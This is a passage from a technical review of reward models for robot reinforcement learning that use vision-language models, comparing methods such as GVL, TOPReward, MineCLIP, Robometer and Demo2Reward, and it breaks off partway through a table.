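The wording of the goal also mattered. On the phone, "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]". Baumli and colleagues think this is because CLIP learned from captions, which describe pictures and seldom give commands. However, they ranked the wordings by the true reward of the resulting agents, which is impossible without a reward function. Users must also choose the list of other goals, the temperature and the threshold, so the first task takes more than a sentence. All of these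 choices apply to the whole environment, and once they are made, adding another task there takes only a sentence.

### Progress from shuffled frames

By 2024, generative VLMs could take in dozens of images at once, enough for a whole episode. The obvious prompt presents the frames in order and asks how complete the task is at each one. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, found that this prompt produces steadily rising estimates for nearly every video, including failures. The model can produce a plausible answer from the order of the frames without using their content, much like a reward model trained only on successes.

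Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), removes this cue by shuffling the frames. A program picks 30 frames from the recording, shuffles all but the first, and sends them to the VLM with the task description. The VLM writes a whole-number percentage for each frame, and the program puts the percentages back in the original order. The first frame stays in place to mark the start of the episode, because many robot videos look just as plausible when played backwards.

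The VLM writes its percentages one after another, with all the frames and its earlier answers in view, which keeps them consistent. Ma and colleagues tested how much this matters on recordings from RT-1, a large robot dataset. They measured value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the percentages and the true order of the frames, which is 1 if the percentages rise from start to finish. GVL averaged 0.74, compared with −0.08 when they asked the VLM about each frame separately.

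VOC also serves as a success detector in their work. In failed attempts the robot tends to repeat itself or wander, which makes the frames hard to put in order, so Ma and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if its VOC was above 0.5. This is an indirect test, and a robot that moves smoothly towards the wrong object might well pass it. They also used the scores to train policies on demonstrations, giving each action the weight

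exp(τ(vₖ₊₁ − vₖ))

where vₖ is the progress score before the action, vₖ₊₁ is the score after it, and τ sets how strongly the difference counts. An action that moves the task from 40% to 55% therefore influences the policy more than one that leaves it at 40%.

GVL's prompt can include solved examples, meaning other recordings with shuffled frames and the correct percentages. On 250 difficult tasks for a two-armed robot, one example of the same task raised the median VOC from 0.12 to 0.37. Recordings of people doing the task also helped. The weights stay unchanged, but the user has to supply a demonstration. It doesn't need to be labeled, because the percentages come from each frame's time in the recording. GVL is also limited on stirring and wiping, which have no unique order of frames to recover. In this form, it needs the complete recording, so it can't reward an agent that is still acting.

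### The probability of one word

GVL asks a lot of a model, which has to follow a long instruction and write 30 sensible numbers. It works best with closed models such as Gemini and does poorly with open ones. *TOPReward* attributes this to the numbers, on the hypothesis that open VLMs understand the videos well enough but are bad at expressing progress as a percentage. Its solution is to have the model write nothing. The prompt shows the video so far, states that the robot in it completes the task, and asks whether the statement is true. The reward after t frames is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "True" as its next word:

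rₜ = log p(True | frames 1 to t, instruction)

Repeating the query with longer and longer stretches of the video gives a progress curve. Taking the logarithm of the probability makes early progress easier to see. If the probability goes from 0.02 to 0.2 and then to 0.6, the reward goes from −3.9 to −1.6 and then to −0.5. The first step raises the reward about twice as much as the second, even though the task still looks unfinished after it.

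An earlier version of the method used the probability of the instruction itself, given the video. It worked less well, probably because a model assigns a high probability to "apple" in "peel the apple" as soon as an apple appears, peeled or not. Among the possible answers to a question about whether the task was complete, the probability of "True" differed most between successful and failed episodes. That comparison used episodes with known outcomes, but the same word is then used for every task.

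For plots and benchmarks, *TOPReward* also rescales each episode's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The rescaled score cannot serve as a live reward, because the highest score is unknown until the episode ends. It would also hide failures, since an episode whose probability never exceeds 0.04 still reaches 1. The raw score avoids both problems and varies with the instruction. Over 150 successful episodes, it averaged −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with instructions from other tasks.

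The method is sensitive to formatting, however. Chat interfaces wrap each message in extra markup, and adding this markup cut the VOC of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from 0.945 to 0.500. Gemini's interface always adds it, which may be why GVL did better than *TOPReward* with Gemini 2.5 Pro, although *TOPReward* did far better with the open models. According to Memmel and colleagues, newer Gemini models don't provide word probabilities, so the method doesn't work with those models.

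*Training-Free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs* instead has the VLM break the task into subgoals and estimate how many are already complete, then derives the reward by tracking changes in their status. It starts from a less optimistic premise than the other papers, that accurate rewards are still hard to get without finetuning because VLMs are trained on little robotics data and are slow to run.

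### Describing the video before judging it

VLMs also tend to report progress in failed attempts when a prompt asks them directly how much progress was made. Memmel and colleagues attribute this to the task instruction. A model told that the robot is supposed to put fruit in a bowl tends to describe the video as if that were happening. Their method, Describe and Assess, therefore withholds the instruction from the step that describes the video.

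The first call receives the instruction and the video and lists the objects in the scene, including those irrelevant to the task. The describing call then receives this list and a small number of frames, for example eight, but not the instruction, and writes an objective description of each frame. Finally, the assessing call receives the instruction and the descriptions, but no images. It first writes a success criterion, which is a description of the scene with the task fully complete, and then gives each frame a percentage relative to that criterion. A program fills in the values between these frames. All the calls can go to the same VLM, as long as they share no context.

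In one test, the criterion required the robot to measure out coffee beans until the scale showed 16.0 grams. The robot stopped at 14.8 grams, and the score rose to 92% and stayed there. In another, the robot had to turn on a light bulb. It touched the switch without flipping it, touched the bulb, and retreated. The score rose to 30% and fell back to 0%. Neither a success detector nor a method that assumes steady progress would produce curves like these.

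The prompt for the assessing call forbids the model from treating a different object as the one in the instruction, even if it could serve the same purpose. The model must give 0% throughout if none of the required objects is present. Before answering, it must also reconsider whether the task is complete.

The separation isn't total, because the call that lists the objects has seen the instruction. Memmel and colleagues accept this because a describer without guidance may leave out the object that matters, or identify a book only by its orange spine when the instruction gives its title. They measured the effect of each component with Gemini 3.7 Flash on a benchmark from *Robometer*, where a reward model has to rank good, mediocre and failed attempts and is scored by Kendall's τ.

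| Success criterion | Separate description | Object list | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.486 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.561 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.343 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.546 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.457 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.626 |

Describing the video separately without the object list lowers the score below that of a plain prompt, even with a success criterion. With the list, the description adds about 0.06, whether or not there is a criterion. The criterion adds about another 0.08 and needs no extra call, which makes it a good first change to try. In their text, Memmel and colleagues report gains over the plain prompt of 0.18 for the criterion alone and 0.26 for the full method, but their table shows gains of only 0.075 and 0.140. The table covers one model and one benchmark and has no error bars, so differences of a few hundredths may not mean much.

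Describe and Assess can reward only what its descriptions contain. Memmel and colleagues list precise spatial relations and distances as weak points because they are hard to put into words. A block hovering a centimetre above another may get the same description as one resting on it, and the assessing call then cannot distinguish the two.

### How free the improvement is

There is good evidence that rewards improve with the base model. On the *Robometer* benchmark, a plain prompt scored 0.278 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.515 with the later Gemini 3.1 Pro. Describe and Assess rose from 0.407 to 0.620 with the same change of model. Changing the model therefore helped more than switching from the plain prompt to Describe and Assess, which added 0.129 with the older model and 0.105 with the newer one. Memmel and colleagues found the same upward trend for Describe and Assess across 28 models from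 four families, using price as a rough measure of capability.

A larger model does not improve every method consistently. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL with the 32-billion-parameter version in *TOPReward* raised its VOC slightly on one collection of robot recordings, from 0.874 to 0.890, but lowered it on another, from 0.942 to 0.864. A user without labelled episodes would not notice such a fall, so anyone who plans to switch models should probably keep a few dozen to test each new one. This takes far less work than finetuning, but more than writing a sentence to describe the task.

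Part of the improvement may also come from training on robotics data. Gemini 4 Argon did well on the *Robometer* benchmark with a plain prompt, and Describe and Assess did not improve its score. Memmel and colleagues suspect that Google had trained the model on the benchmark's data, noting that Google advertises the model for estimating robots' progress. If they are right, the score overstates how well the model would judge new tasks. Training on robot data still helps users, who get a better reward without collecting any labels, but the improvement then comes from the kind of training that the unchanged model was supposed to make unnecessary.

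## The case for training one reward model on many tasks

If training on robot recordings makes a VLM better at judging robots, one team can do that training and everyone else can use the resulting general reward model. Users describe a new task to it in a sentence, just as they would with an unchanged model. Its developers still need a great many examples, but they only have to collect them once.

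Training one reward model on many tasks can only work if judging different tasks has something in common. A half-open drawer looks nothing like a half-folded shirt, so the model has to learn something more abstract than appearance, such as how to check a picture against each part of an instruction. Whether it learns this depends largely on the training data.

### Narrated videos of Minecraft

An early attempt used Minecraft, a computer game in which players explore a 3D world, gather materials, fight monsters and build whatever they like. For *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) collected more than 730,000 narrated gameplay videos from YouTube, totalling 33 years. They paired 640,000 short clips from these videos with the words spoken around each moment, then trained CLIP further on the pairs. Nobody labelled success or progress, so the resulting model, MineCLIP, learned only which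 words go with which footage.

MineCLIP encodes the agent's last 16 frames one by one, and a small network combines them into a single vector. Training changed this network and the last two layers of CLIP's image and text encoders. To compute a reward, a program compares the clip with the goal, such as "shear a sheep", and with other descriptions, such as "milk a cow". MineCLIP returns the probability P that the goal is the best match among all N descriptions, and the agent receives

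r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

With four descriptions, random guessing would give each a probability of 0.25. The reward is the probability minus 0.25, or zero if the probability is below 0.25, so a probability of 0.70 gives a reward of 0.45. Without this subtraction, the success rate fell from 83.5% to 0% for hunting a cow and from 64.5% to 8.6% for milking one.

The formula failed in a different way for stationary targets. An agent told to find a portal learned to stare at it from a distance, because every frame with the portal in view earned a reward. For such tasks, Fan and colleagues instead used the change in probability from one step to the next as the reward, so staring earned nothing. But this second formula ruined performance on the animal tasks. MineCLIP needed no further training for a new task, but someone had to choose the formula for each kind of task.

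The table gives success rates in per cent for eight tasks where the game can check the outcome. On these tasks, agents with the MineCLIP reward also received the game's own success signal, so the column for that signal alone shows how they would have done without MineCLIP.

| Task | MineCLIP | Hand-written reward | Success signal alone | Unchanged CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
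| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 48.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 52.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 41.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 87.5 | 47.8 | 0.0 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

MineCLIP averages 37% across the eight tasks, compared with 45% for the hand-written reward and 7% for the success signal alone. Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between MineCLIP and the hand-written reward, but their test could easily have missed one because there were only eight tasks and results varied by as much as 40 points between runs. MineCLIP's advantage over unchanged CLIP is much clearer. Fan and colleagues suspect that CLIP's scores were misleading because Minecraft's animals look so unlike real ones.

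Agents also trained on four tasks that had no programmed success check, with MineCLIP as the only reward. They laid carpet 97.6% of the time and dug holes 91.6% of the time, but found an ocean or a portal in only about a third of attempts. These success rates are also based on MineCLIP's scores. Its success labels had closely matched human judgments on 200 recordings per task, but a policy trained on a model's score may exploit the model's errors, and the same model may then count those failures as successes.

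### Rewarding the approach

Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) describe such an error in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*. An agent trained with the released MineCLIP to hunt a chicken kept looking at the sky, apparently because the sky earned a high reward. They traced this to the training clips, since people who narrate their games often talk about things that aren't on screen. They also found that MineCLIP gave a similarly high reward whenever the target was in view, at any distance, which gives little guidance to an agent chasing an animal that runs away.

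They started with the data, transcribing the audio again with a better speech recogniser and selecting passages that mention the game's creatures and materials. They then split each clip wherever the scene changed and kept the part that best matched the words. Finally, they kept the clips with the best match overall and the largest view of the creature or material mentioned. This left 640,000 clips, the same number MineCLIP had used.

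Their second change was to the training objective. They assumed that an agent close to its target is further along in its task, and used the target's size in the picture as a stand-in for progress. Giving less weight to clips with small targets didn't work, because the model still learned to separate matching from mismatched pairs. So they deliberately mislabelled some clips. During training, a program swaps a correctly matched clip for a random one with probability

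P_swap = 0.5 · max(0, 1 − a/τ)

where a is the share of the picture that the target fills and τ is a threshold. Suppose τ is 10%. A cow that fills 5% of the picture then has its clip swapped a quarter of the time, and a cow that fills 10% or more never does. The model becomes less confident about distant cows, so its score rises as the agent approaches.

The resulting model, CLIP4MC, made little difference to milking, shearing and fighting spiders, which agents could already do well with the released MineCLIP. It helped much more with hunting. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over four runs.

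| Task | Released MineCLIP | MineCLIP retrained on the cleaned clips | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 11.6 | 17.3 | 39.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5 | 33.0 | 45.9 |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5 | 14.1 | 30.6 |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0 | 15.3 | 26.1 |

The models rank in the same order on all four tasks, which is reassuring because the standard errors for the two MineCLIP versions reach 18 points. However, Jiang and colleagues chose between versions of their own two models based on how well agents performed on these tasks. The released MineCLIP didn't have that advantage, and a user with a new task wouldn't have it either. The released model's 11.6% success rate on hunting a cow is also far below the 83.5% that Fan and colleagues reported with a different training setup, so success rates from the two projects aren't directly comparable.

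Experiments in Minecraft showed that a reward model trained once could supply rewards for a dozen or more tasks described only in text. But all the tasks took place in the same game, and its players had already narrated decades of footage. Also, how large the target appears is a plausible measure of progress only for tasks that consist mostly of getting close to something.

### Failures made from successes

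Robotics has large public collections of demonstrations, though it doesn't have millions of players who narrate what they do. The largest collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. But if nearly every video in the training set shows a success worth 5 out of 5, a model can fit the data almost perfectly by predicting 5 every time.

Lee and colleagues therefore made their own failures for RoboReward. They took at most 1,200 episodes from each dataset in the collection, so that the most repetitive ones wouldn't dominate, and gave each episode a 5. The rest of the process runs automatically:

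1. A language model corrects the spelling and grammar of the instructions without changing their meaning.
2. A VLM describes each successful video in detail.
3. A language model uses the description to write other instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all.
4. A program cuts copies of the video short at an early, middle or late point and keeps the original instruction.
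5. A VLM checks every new example against the scoring rubric and discards those with an unclear instruction or a wrong score.

For example, one video shows a robot placing a pepper in a pot on a stove. If the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, the video gets partial credit, since the robot did move the pepper. If the instruction is to clean the pot, it gets a 1. The video is the same in both cases, so the model can only get both scores right by using the instruction. Cutting a video short changes what it shows but keeps the instruction the same, so the model has to detect what the robot hasn't done yet.

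Lee and colleagues added recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies and score each attempt from 0 to 100. The recordings include real failures, but all come from one type of robot. They brought the training set to 45,072 examples. Lee and colleagues made sure that no task description appeared in both the training and test sets. They then finetuned the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL and kept the checkpoint that did best on a separate validation set.

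To find out which data mattered, they retrained the smaller model with parts of the data removed. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct scores on the 1-to-5 scale. The last row shows the same base model before finetuning.

| Training data | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
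| No manufactured failures of either kind | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| None (unchanged Qwen3-VL) | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Finetuning without manufactured failures made the model considerably worse than leaving it unchanged. The only real failures in its training data came from RoboArena's robot, and on that robot it did slightly better than the model trained on everything. Its data for the other robots contained only successes, and it apparently learned to predict success for them. Training on more robots therefore doesn't make a reward model general unless the data includes failures from those robots too.

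The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues built most of the benchmark with the same relabelling and cutting, though people checked every test example. A model trained without shortened videos was therefore at a disadvantage on a test that contained many of them. On RoboArena, where the failures were real, adding manufactured ones changed almost nothing. The ablation shows that training on manufactured failures teaches a model to recognise manufactured failures on many robots. It doesn't test whether this training helps with real failures on a robot when the training set contains no real failures from that robot.

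Videos of successful attempts cut short may not be enough to teach a reward model to recognize failure. They show a robot that is doing well but hasn't finished, whereas real robots drop things, knock them over and put them in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues found that VLMs notice a dropped object far more often than one delivered to the wrong destination. They also found that larger models score much like smaller ones from the same series, which suggests that a larger model won't make up for a lack of failure examples.

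### Learning from comparisons

Real failures are plentiful, because every robot policy produces them while it is learning, but they are hard to score. Elapsed time can provide the labels for a successful recording, but it is unclear what score the fortieth frame should get if the robot picked up a cup, dropped it and picked it up again.

*Robometer* can learn from a failed attempt without a progress score, using only the fact that it is worse than a successful attempt at the same task. Its developers could therefore include unlabeled failures in RBM-1M, its training set of more than a million recordings. The set covers 21 kinds of robot and also contains simulated tasks and videos of people.

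The model starts from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and has three small added networks, each with its own training objective. The total loss, the quantity that training reduces, is their sum:

L = L_progress + L_success + L_preference

The progress network gives every frame a score from 0 to 1. In successful recordings, the target is the share of the recording that has elapsed. The network assigns a probability to each of ten steps from 0 to 1, and the score is the average of those steps weighted by probability. The success network learns to label only the last frame of a successful recording as a success. Some operators had kept recording after the task was done, so the developers looked at ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended.

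The preference network sees two recordings and predicts which one better fulfils the instruction. The training pairs come from three sources:

- Two attempts at the same task with different outcomes, such as a success and a failure.
- Two recordings of different tasks, with the instruction for only one of them. The other recording also gets a progress target of 0 throughout, however well the robot did its own task.
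- A successful recording and a copy that runs partly or wholly backwards, with progress targets that fall as the robot undoes its work.

Both recordings always have eight frames because the model might otherwise learn that failures tend to be longer. A user needs only one recording to get a reward. The progress score for a frame depends only on that frame and earlier ones, so the model can give rewards while an agent is still acting.

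The developers then removed parts of this design. They tested each version on 976 new recordings from three institutions, using the same measures as in their RoboFAC experiment.

| Version | Rise with time in successes | Ranking of attempts (Kendall's τ) | Gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress and success only, no failed recordings | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
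| With preferences and failed recordings | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Same data, but ReWiND's network instead of a VLM | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The first column hardly changes across the first three rows, while the ranking score doubles. Zhang and colleagues warn that a benchmark made up only of successful demonstrations can't distinguish real progress from elapsed time. This table is a good example, because testing only on successes would have made it look as if preferences and failures added nothing.

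Most of the improvement came from the comparisons, before the model had seen any real failures. Pairs with the wrong instruction or a reversed video raised τ from 0.31 to 0.54, and real failures added another 0.10. Failures contributed more in a smaller simulated experiment, where comparisons raised τ from 0.63 to 0.74, and adding 1,929 failed recordings to 1,709 successful ones raised it to 0.92. These results fill part of the gap left by RoboReward's ablation, because the test recordings included real failures on robots and in scenes that the model hadn't seen.

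The last row shows how much a general reward model depends on its base model. ReWiND's network was trained on the same million recordings but couldn't rank new attempts at all. Training from scratch had worked well for Mahmoudieh and colleagues, but their model only had to recognise a few relations between coloured blocks and pucks.

Data also mattered more than the training method. The *Robometer* model reached a τ of 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, compared with 0.50 for the RoboReward model of the same size. Training it on RBM-1M instead raised τ by another 0.09.

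Other groups want still more examples of failure. *Position* (2026) argues that current reward models for robots systematically rate robot behaviour more favourably than human evaluators do, and calls on companies and laboratories to release recordings of failed, noisy and dangerous behaviour. *FailureGen* (2026) uses a world model, a network that predicts video of what a robot would see if it moved in a given way, to generate new failures from a small number of recorded ones. Adding these to the training data improved recognition of failures in real recordings of two-armed industrial robots.

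### Three models trained on the order of frames

Wu and colleagues trained Large Reward Models without examples of failure, relying entirely on their elapsed-time labels. The recordings came from 24 sources: 20 robot datasets from Open X-Embodiment, two collections of first-person videos of people handling objects, and two simulators.

They also trained three separate reward models, one each for progress, success and preferences, all starting from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. A user picks whichever suits the task. None of them has an added network like Robometer's. The models work with or without the first frame of the episode because only some training examples include it.

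The progress model learned to write out its reasoning before the score, but omits it when supplying rewards. The preference model always writes a short comparison of the two frames first. It takes about 7 seconds per query, compared with 0.36 seconds for the progress model, which is a serious drawback when training needs many thousands of rewards.

For the preference model, Wu and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, a method from language-model training. Let y₁ be the answer that agrees with the true order of the frames and y₂ the answer that contradicts it. Training reduces

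−log σ(β [log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))])

Here π(y) is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀(y) is the probability it gave before training, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) for the correct answer grows compared with the ratio for the wrong one. Training raised the rank correlation between the model's choices and the true order from 0.257 to 0.296, a modest gain for a model built for this purpose.

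The progress model's average error of 0.302 is also unimpressive. A model that always answers 0.5 would have an average error of 0.273 if the test frames are spread evenly over the eleven labels from 0 to 1, as the training frames were. Such a model would be useless as a reward because it gives every state the same score. So the error mostly shows that elapsed time is hard to judge from a single frame. In simulated recordings from the policy that Wu and colleagues wanted to improve, the finetuned model's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the simulator's own signals within an episode, so it had learned something useful despite its high average error.

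Wu and colleagues think finetuning improved success detection so little because the base model was already good at recognising goals. The training data may be another reason, since it contains unfinished moments from successful recordings but no failed attempts.

### Dependence on base models and familiar robots

General reward models face two objections that apply less to unchanged models. The first, which also applies to other finetuned models, is that they depend on small open models. RoboReward, Robometer and Large Reward Models all start from versions of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion or 8 billion parameters, and their developers would have to repeat the training to switch to a better VLM.

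Lee and colleagues reply, in effect, that their small model already benefits from larger models, which helped label its training data. The labelling process describes videos, writes instructions and rejects bad examples in several steps, and would be far too slow and complicated to run during reinforcement learning. They instead run it once in advance and use the labels to train a small model that can score an episode in a single step. On their own benchmark, this 8-billion-parameter model made smaller errors than every closed model they tested. They also released the data, so other developers can train a newer base model on it without making the labels again, which makes the first objection much weaker.

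The second objection is that a general model may work only with the robots, cameras and rooms in its training data. *Robometer* makes this criticism of earlier projects, which mostly tested their models on held-out parts of the datasets they had trained on. To address the objection for their own model, its developers collected the 976 new recordings. These show six embodiments (five robots and human hands), three of which are absent from RBM-1M, from a variety of camera angles. The model's ranking score of 0.64 on these recordings is good evidence that it can judge setups it was not trained on.

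RoboReward's errors vary widely across robots, even those that appear in its training data. The 8-billion-parameter model had an average error of 0.665 on the whole benchmark but 1.394 on recordings from one two-armed robot, which is more than a full step on a five-step scale. A user with a robot like that would get much less accurate rewards than the benchmark average suggests.

Some general reward models are still finetuned a little on each task. According to *Robometer*, Robo-Dopamine learns from "frame hops", which are comparisons between frames at different points in a video played forwards or backwards. It takes a picture of the goal as well as the instruction, and its developers finetune it on a single demonstration of each new task. A goal picture can show exactly how far a part has to go into a slot, which a sentence rarely does, but someone has to put the part there and photograph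 it first.

*FIERCE* (2026) also combines the two kinds of training. It trains on RBM-1M, then adds a LoRA update for each task from local successes and failures, and falls back on the general version where there are too few local examples. It uses reversed videos and videos with the wrong instruction only for comparisons, and doesn't count them as verified physical failures. Verified failures require recordings of actual robot failures and the commands the robot was following.

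## Keeping the model frozen and learning something small for each task

If a small update for each task is enough, the VLM's own weights may not have to change. A developer can freeze the VLM and learn something much smaller, such as a better prompt, a small network or a short program. This is appealing because it can fit the reward to the task without losing the VLM's general knowledge, and it needs at most a few demonstrations.

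### Searching for a better instruction

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) first used the unchanged 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL as a success detector while a simulated robot arm learned to put a nut on a peg. The predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. It had learned to reach states that the VLM wrongly classified as successful.

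Demo2Reward changes only the instruction. It needs three demonstrations in simulation, or ten on a real robot, with each frame labeled by whether the task is complete. A program turns a demonstration of T frames into T clips, which all start at the first frame and each run one frame longer than the last. Most clips end before the task is complete, so a few successful demonstrations also provide many negative examples.

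One VLM, the critic, judges the clips using the current instruction. A second VLM, the meta-critic, receives that instruction, a labelled demonstration, the critic's error rates and five clips it misjudged, and writes a new instruction. The critic then judges all the clips again, and the new instruction replaces the old one if it has a higher score on

O = TNR + 0.01 · TPR

TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the critic rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The weight is small because false positives harm training much more than missed successes do.

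It also means that an instruction that makes the critic reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. A search that finds such an instruction rarely goes on to find a useful one. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run ten searches of 100 steps, five with each of two meta-critic sizes, and keep the best instruction. The table shows the critic's answers on the clips used in the search.

| Task | Successes accepted, original instruction | Successes accepted, new instruction | Failures accepted, original | Failures accepted, new |
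|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 100% | 68.8% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 0.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 41.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 33.3% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 0% |

The search removed every false positive, but on the square nut it also lost most of the true positives while removing very few false ones. Policies trained with the new instruction still did better on that task than policies trained with the original. This may be because the VLM judged each episode only at its end, when the gripper is more likely to have let go of the nut, as the new instruction requires.

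Gumbsch and colleagues compared Demo2Reward with other VLM rewards on four tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. All training started from the same imitation policies. Even with the true reward, success peaked at around 60% to 80%. Demo2Reward raised success by up to 40 percentage points and came close to the true reward on pushing a mug under a coffee machine. The unchanged success detector and GVL, which had a demonstration in its prompt, solved some tasks, but much less often. RoboCLIP, which also had a demonstration, and RoboReward achieved little. In a separate test on two of the tasks, showing the success detector a demonstration made the policies trained with it worse, so Demo2Reward's benefit came from rewriting the instruction, not just from having the data.

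Gumbsch and colleagues ran GVL with an open model, but it works better with Gemini, so their result is weak evidence of how GVL performs at its best. They suspect that RoboReward, which was trained on real robots, transfers poorly to simulation. On a real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward matched a hand-written success check. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20 points higher than the unchanged detector's.

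The instructions are odd. One requires a green dot near the coffee machine's spout, and another calls a blue stick red. Two of the three instructions found for closing a box require the robot to have lifted the box off the table, which isn't part of the task. Policies trained with different instructions for the same task did about equally well, so the VLM presumably wasn't applying them literally. Gumbsch and colleagues think such wording matches how the VLM perceives the scene. If so, an instruction tuned to one VLM may not suit another, and a user who switches models should probably repeat the search.

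### Updating a small module during the video

Ziakas and Russo (2025), in *VITA*, leave the task description alone and change a small network while it watches. For each frame, unchanged CLIP produces one vector for the image and one for the task. VITA joins them into a single vector zₜ and makes one small update to the module f, whose weights are θ:

ℓₜ = ‖f(P_K zₜ; θₜ₋₁) − P_V zₜ‖²

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓₜ

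The matrices P_K and P_V produce two versions of zₜ, and the module has to reconstruct the second from the first. This needs no label, since both versions come from the frame. The gradient ∇ℓₜ gives how the error changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. The updated module then processes a third version of the vector, P_Q zₜ, and a small network turns the result into a progress score.

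Each update starts from the weights left by the previous one, so θₜ retains some information from all the earlier frames. This matters for a half-folded shirt, which looks the same whether the robot is folding or unfolding it. Resetting the weights at every frame made the scores worse.

Reconstructing a vector has no obvious connection with progress, so training has to create one. Ziakas and Russo trained the matrices, the starting weights and the final network together so that the progress score would be accurate after an update. They used 2,986 demonstrations of picking up and placing objects, all from one type of robot in four versions of a toy kitchen, and labelled the frames by elapsed time. After this training, the method needs only a description of each new task.

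VITA was tested on ten sets of recordings, nine of which had new scenes, a new robot or both. Some also had new tasks, such as folding and stacking. Its average VOC, the correlation between the scores and the order of the frames, was 0.69, compared with 0.28 for GVL with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.03 for unchanged CLIP.

However, a GRU, a standard small network with memory, also averages 0.69 on top of frozen CLIP. VITA was better on six sets and the GRU on four. A small network without memory averages 0.15. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training a small network with memory, and little from updating its weights during the video. VITA and the GRU also have an advantage over GVL on VOC, because they can score well by tracking how many frames have passed, while GVL gets its frames shuffled.

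VITA did slightly better in two other tests. Ziakas and Russo checked whether VOC was higher for expert demonstrations than for each of five sets of recordings from a heavily randomised controller. With VITA, it was higher than for all five sets, and with the GRU, it was higher than for four. They also trained policies for ten Meta-World tasks using only fixed recordings. Policies trained with VITA's rewards scored 0.815, compared with 0.779 for the simulator's own graded reward and 0.746 to 0.785 for the other CLIP-based rewards. The recordings were all expert demonstrations, so a policy could probably do fairly well by copying them whatever the reward.

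### Training a small reward network on the VLM's choices

An older hybrid uses the frozen VLM to label data and trains a separate network to give the rewards. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, start with an untrained policy and an untrained reward network. The agent acts and stores its pictures. At intervals, a program draws random pairs of pictures and the VLM compares them in two steps, first describing how well each one meets the goal and then choosing one. The program discards a pair if the VLM sees no difference. The reward network r learns from the remaining choices through the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that picture 1 is better than picture 0:

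P(1 beats 0) = exp r(s₁) / (exp r(s₀) + exp r(s₁))

If the network gives the pictures rewards of 2 and 1, this probability is 0.73. Training adjusts the network to make the VLM's choices more probable. The program then recomputes the rewards for everything the agent has done so far, and the cycle repeats. Only the goal description in the prompt changes between tasks.

Wang and colleagues tested this on seven simulated tasks, including folding cloth and straightening a rope. The method beat CLIP similarity on all seven, and matched or beat training on perfect comparisons on six. It also beat a version in which the same VLM gave each picture a score from 0 to 1 and the network learned to predict the scores. For opening a drawer, most of the scores were apparently 0, so the network learned to predict 0 for everything, whereas a comparison can still show which drawer is further open.

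The VLM often chose wrong when two pictures showed similar progress and was more reliable when the difference was clear. The resulting rewards were noisy but good enough to train on. But Wang and colleagues made the VLM's job easier by hiding the robot in the Meta-World pictures, and they switched from Gemini Pro to GPT-4V for the cloth task because Gemini did poorly on it.

Several later papers change what the small network learns. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) returns to absolute ratings, while *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) drops the reward network and trains the policy directly on the VLM's preferences. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) finetunes its VLM, a contrastive model, on a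 limited number of more reliable labels, and trains the reward network on both those labels and the VLM's.

In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna rank three to five pictures per query. Their reward network learns from the whole ranking with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best picture, then the best of the rest, and so on. They also tried splitting each ranking into pairs, six for a ranking of four pictures, and using the Bradley-Terry model. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs. The oracle is their reference for how well training could go.

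| Feedback | VLM queries per run | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, two-step prompt (RL-VLM-F) | 1,456 | 92 | 39 | 28 |
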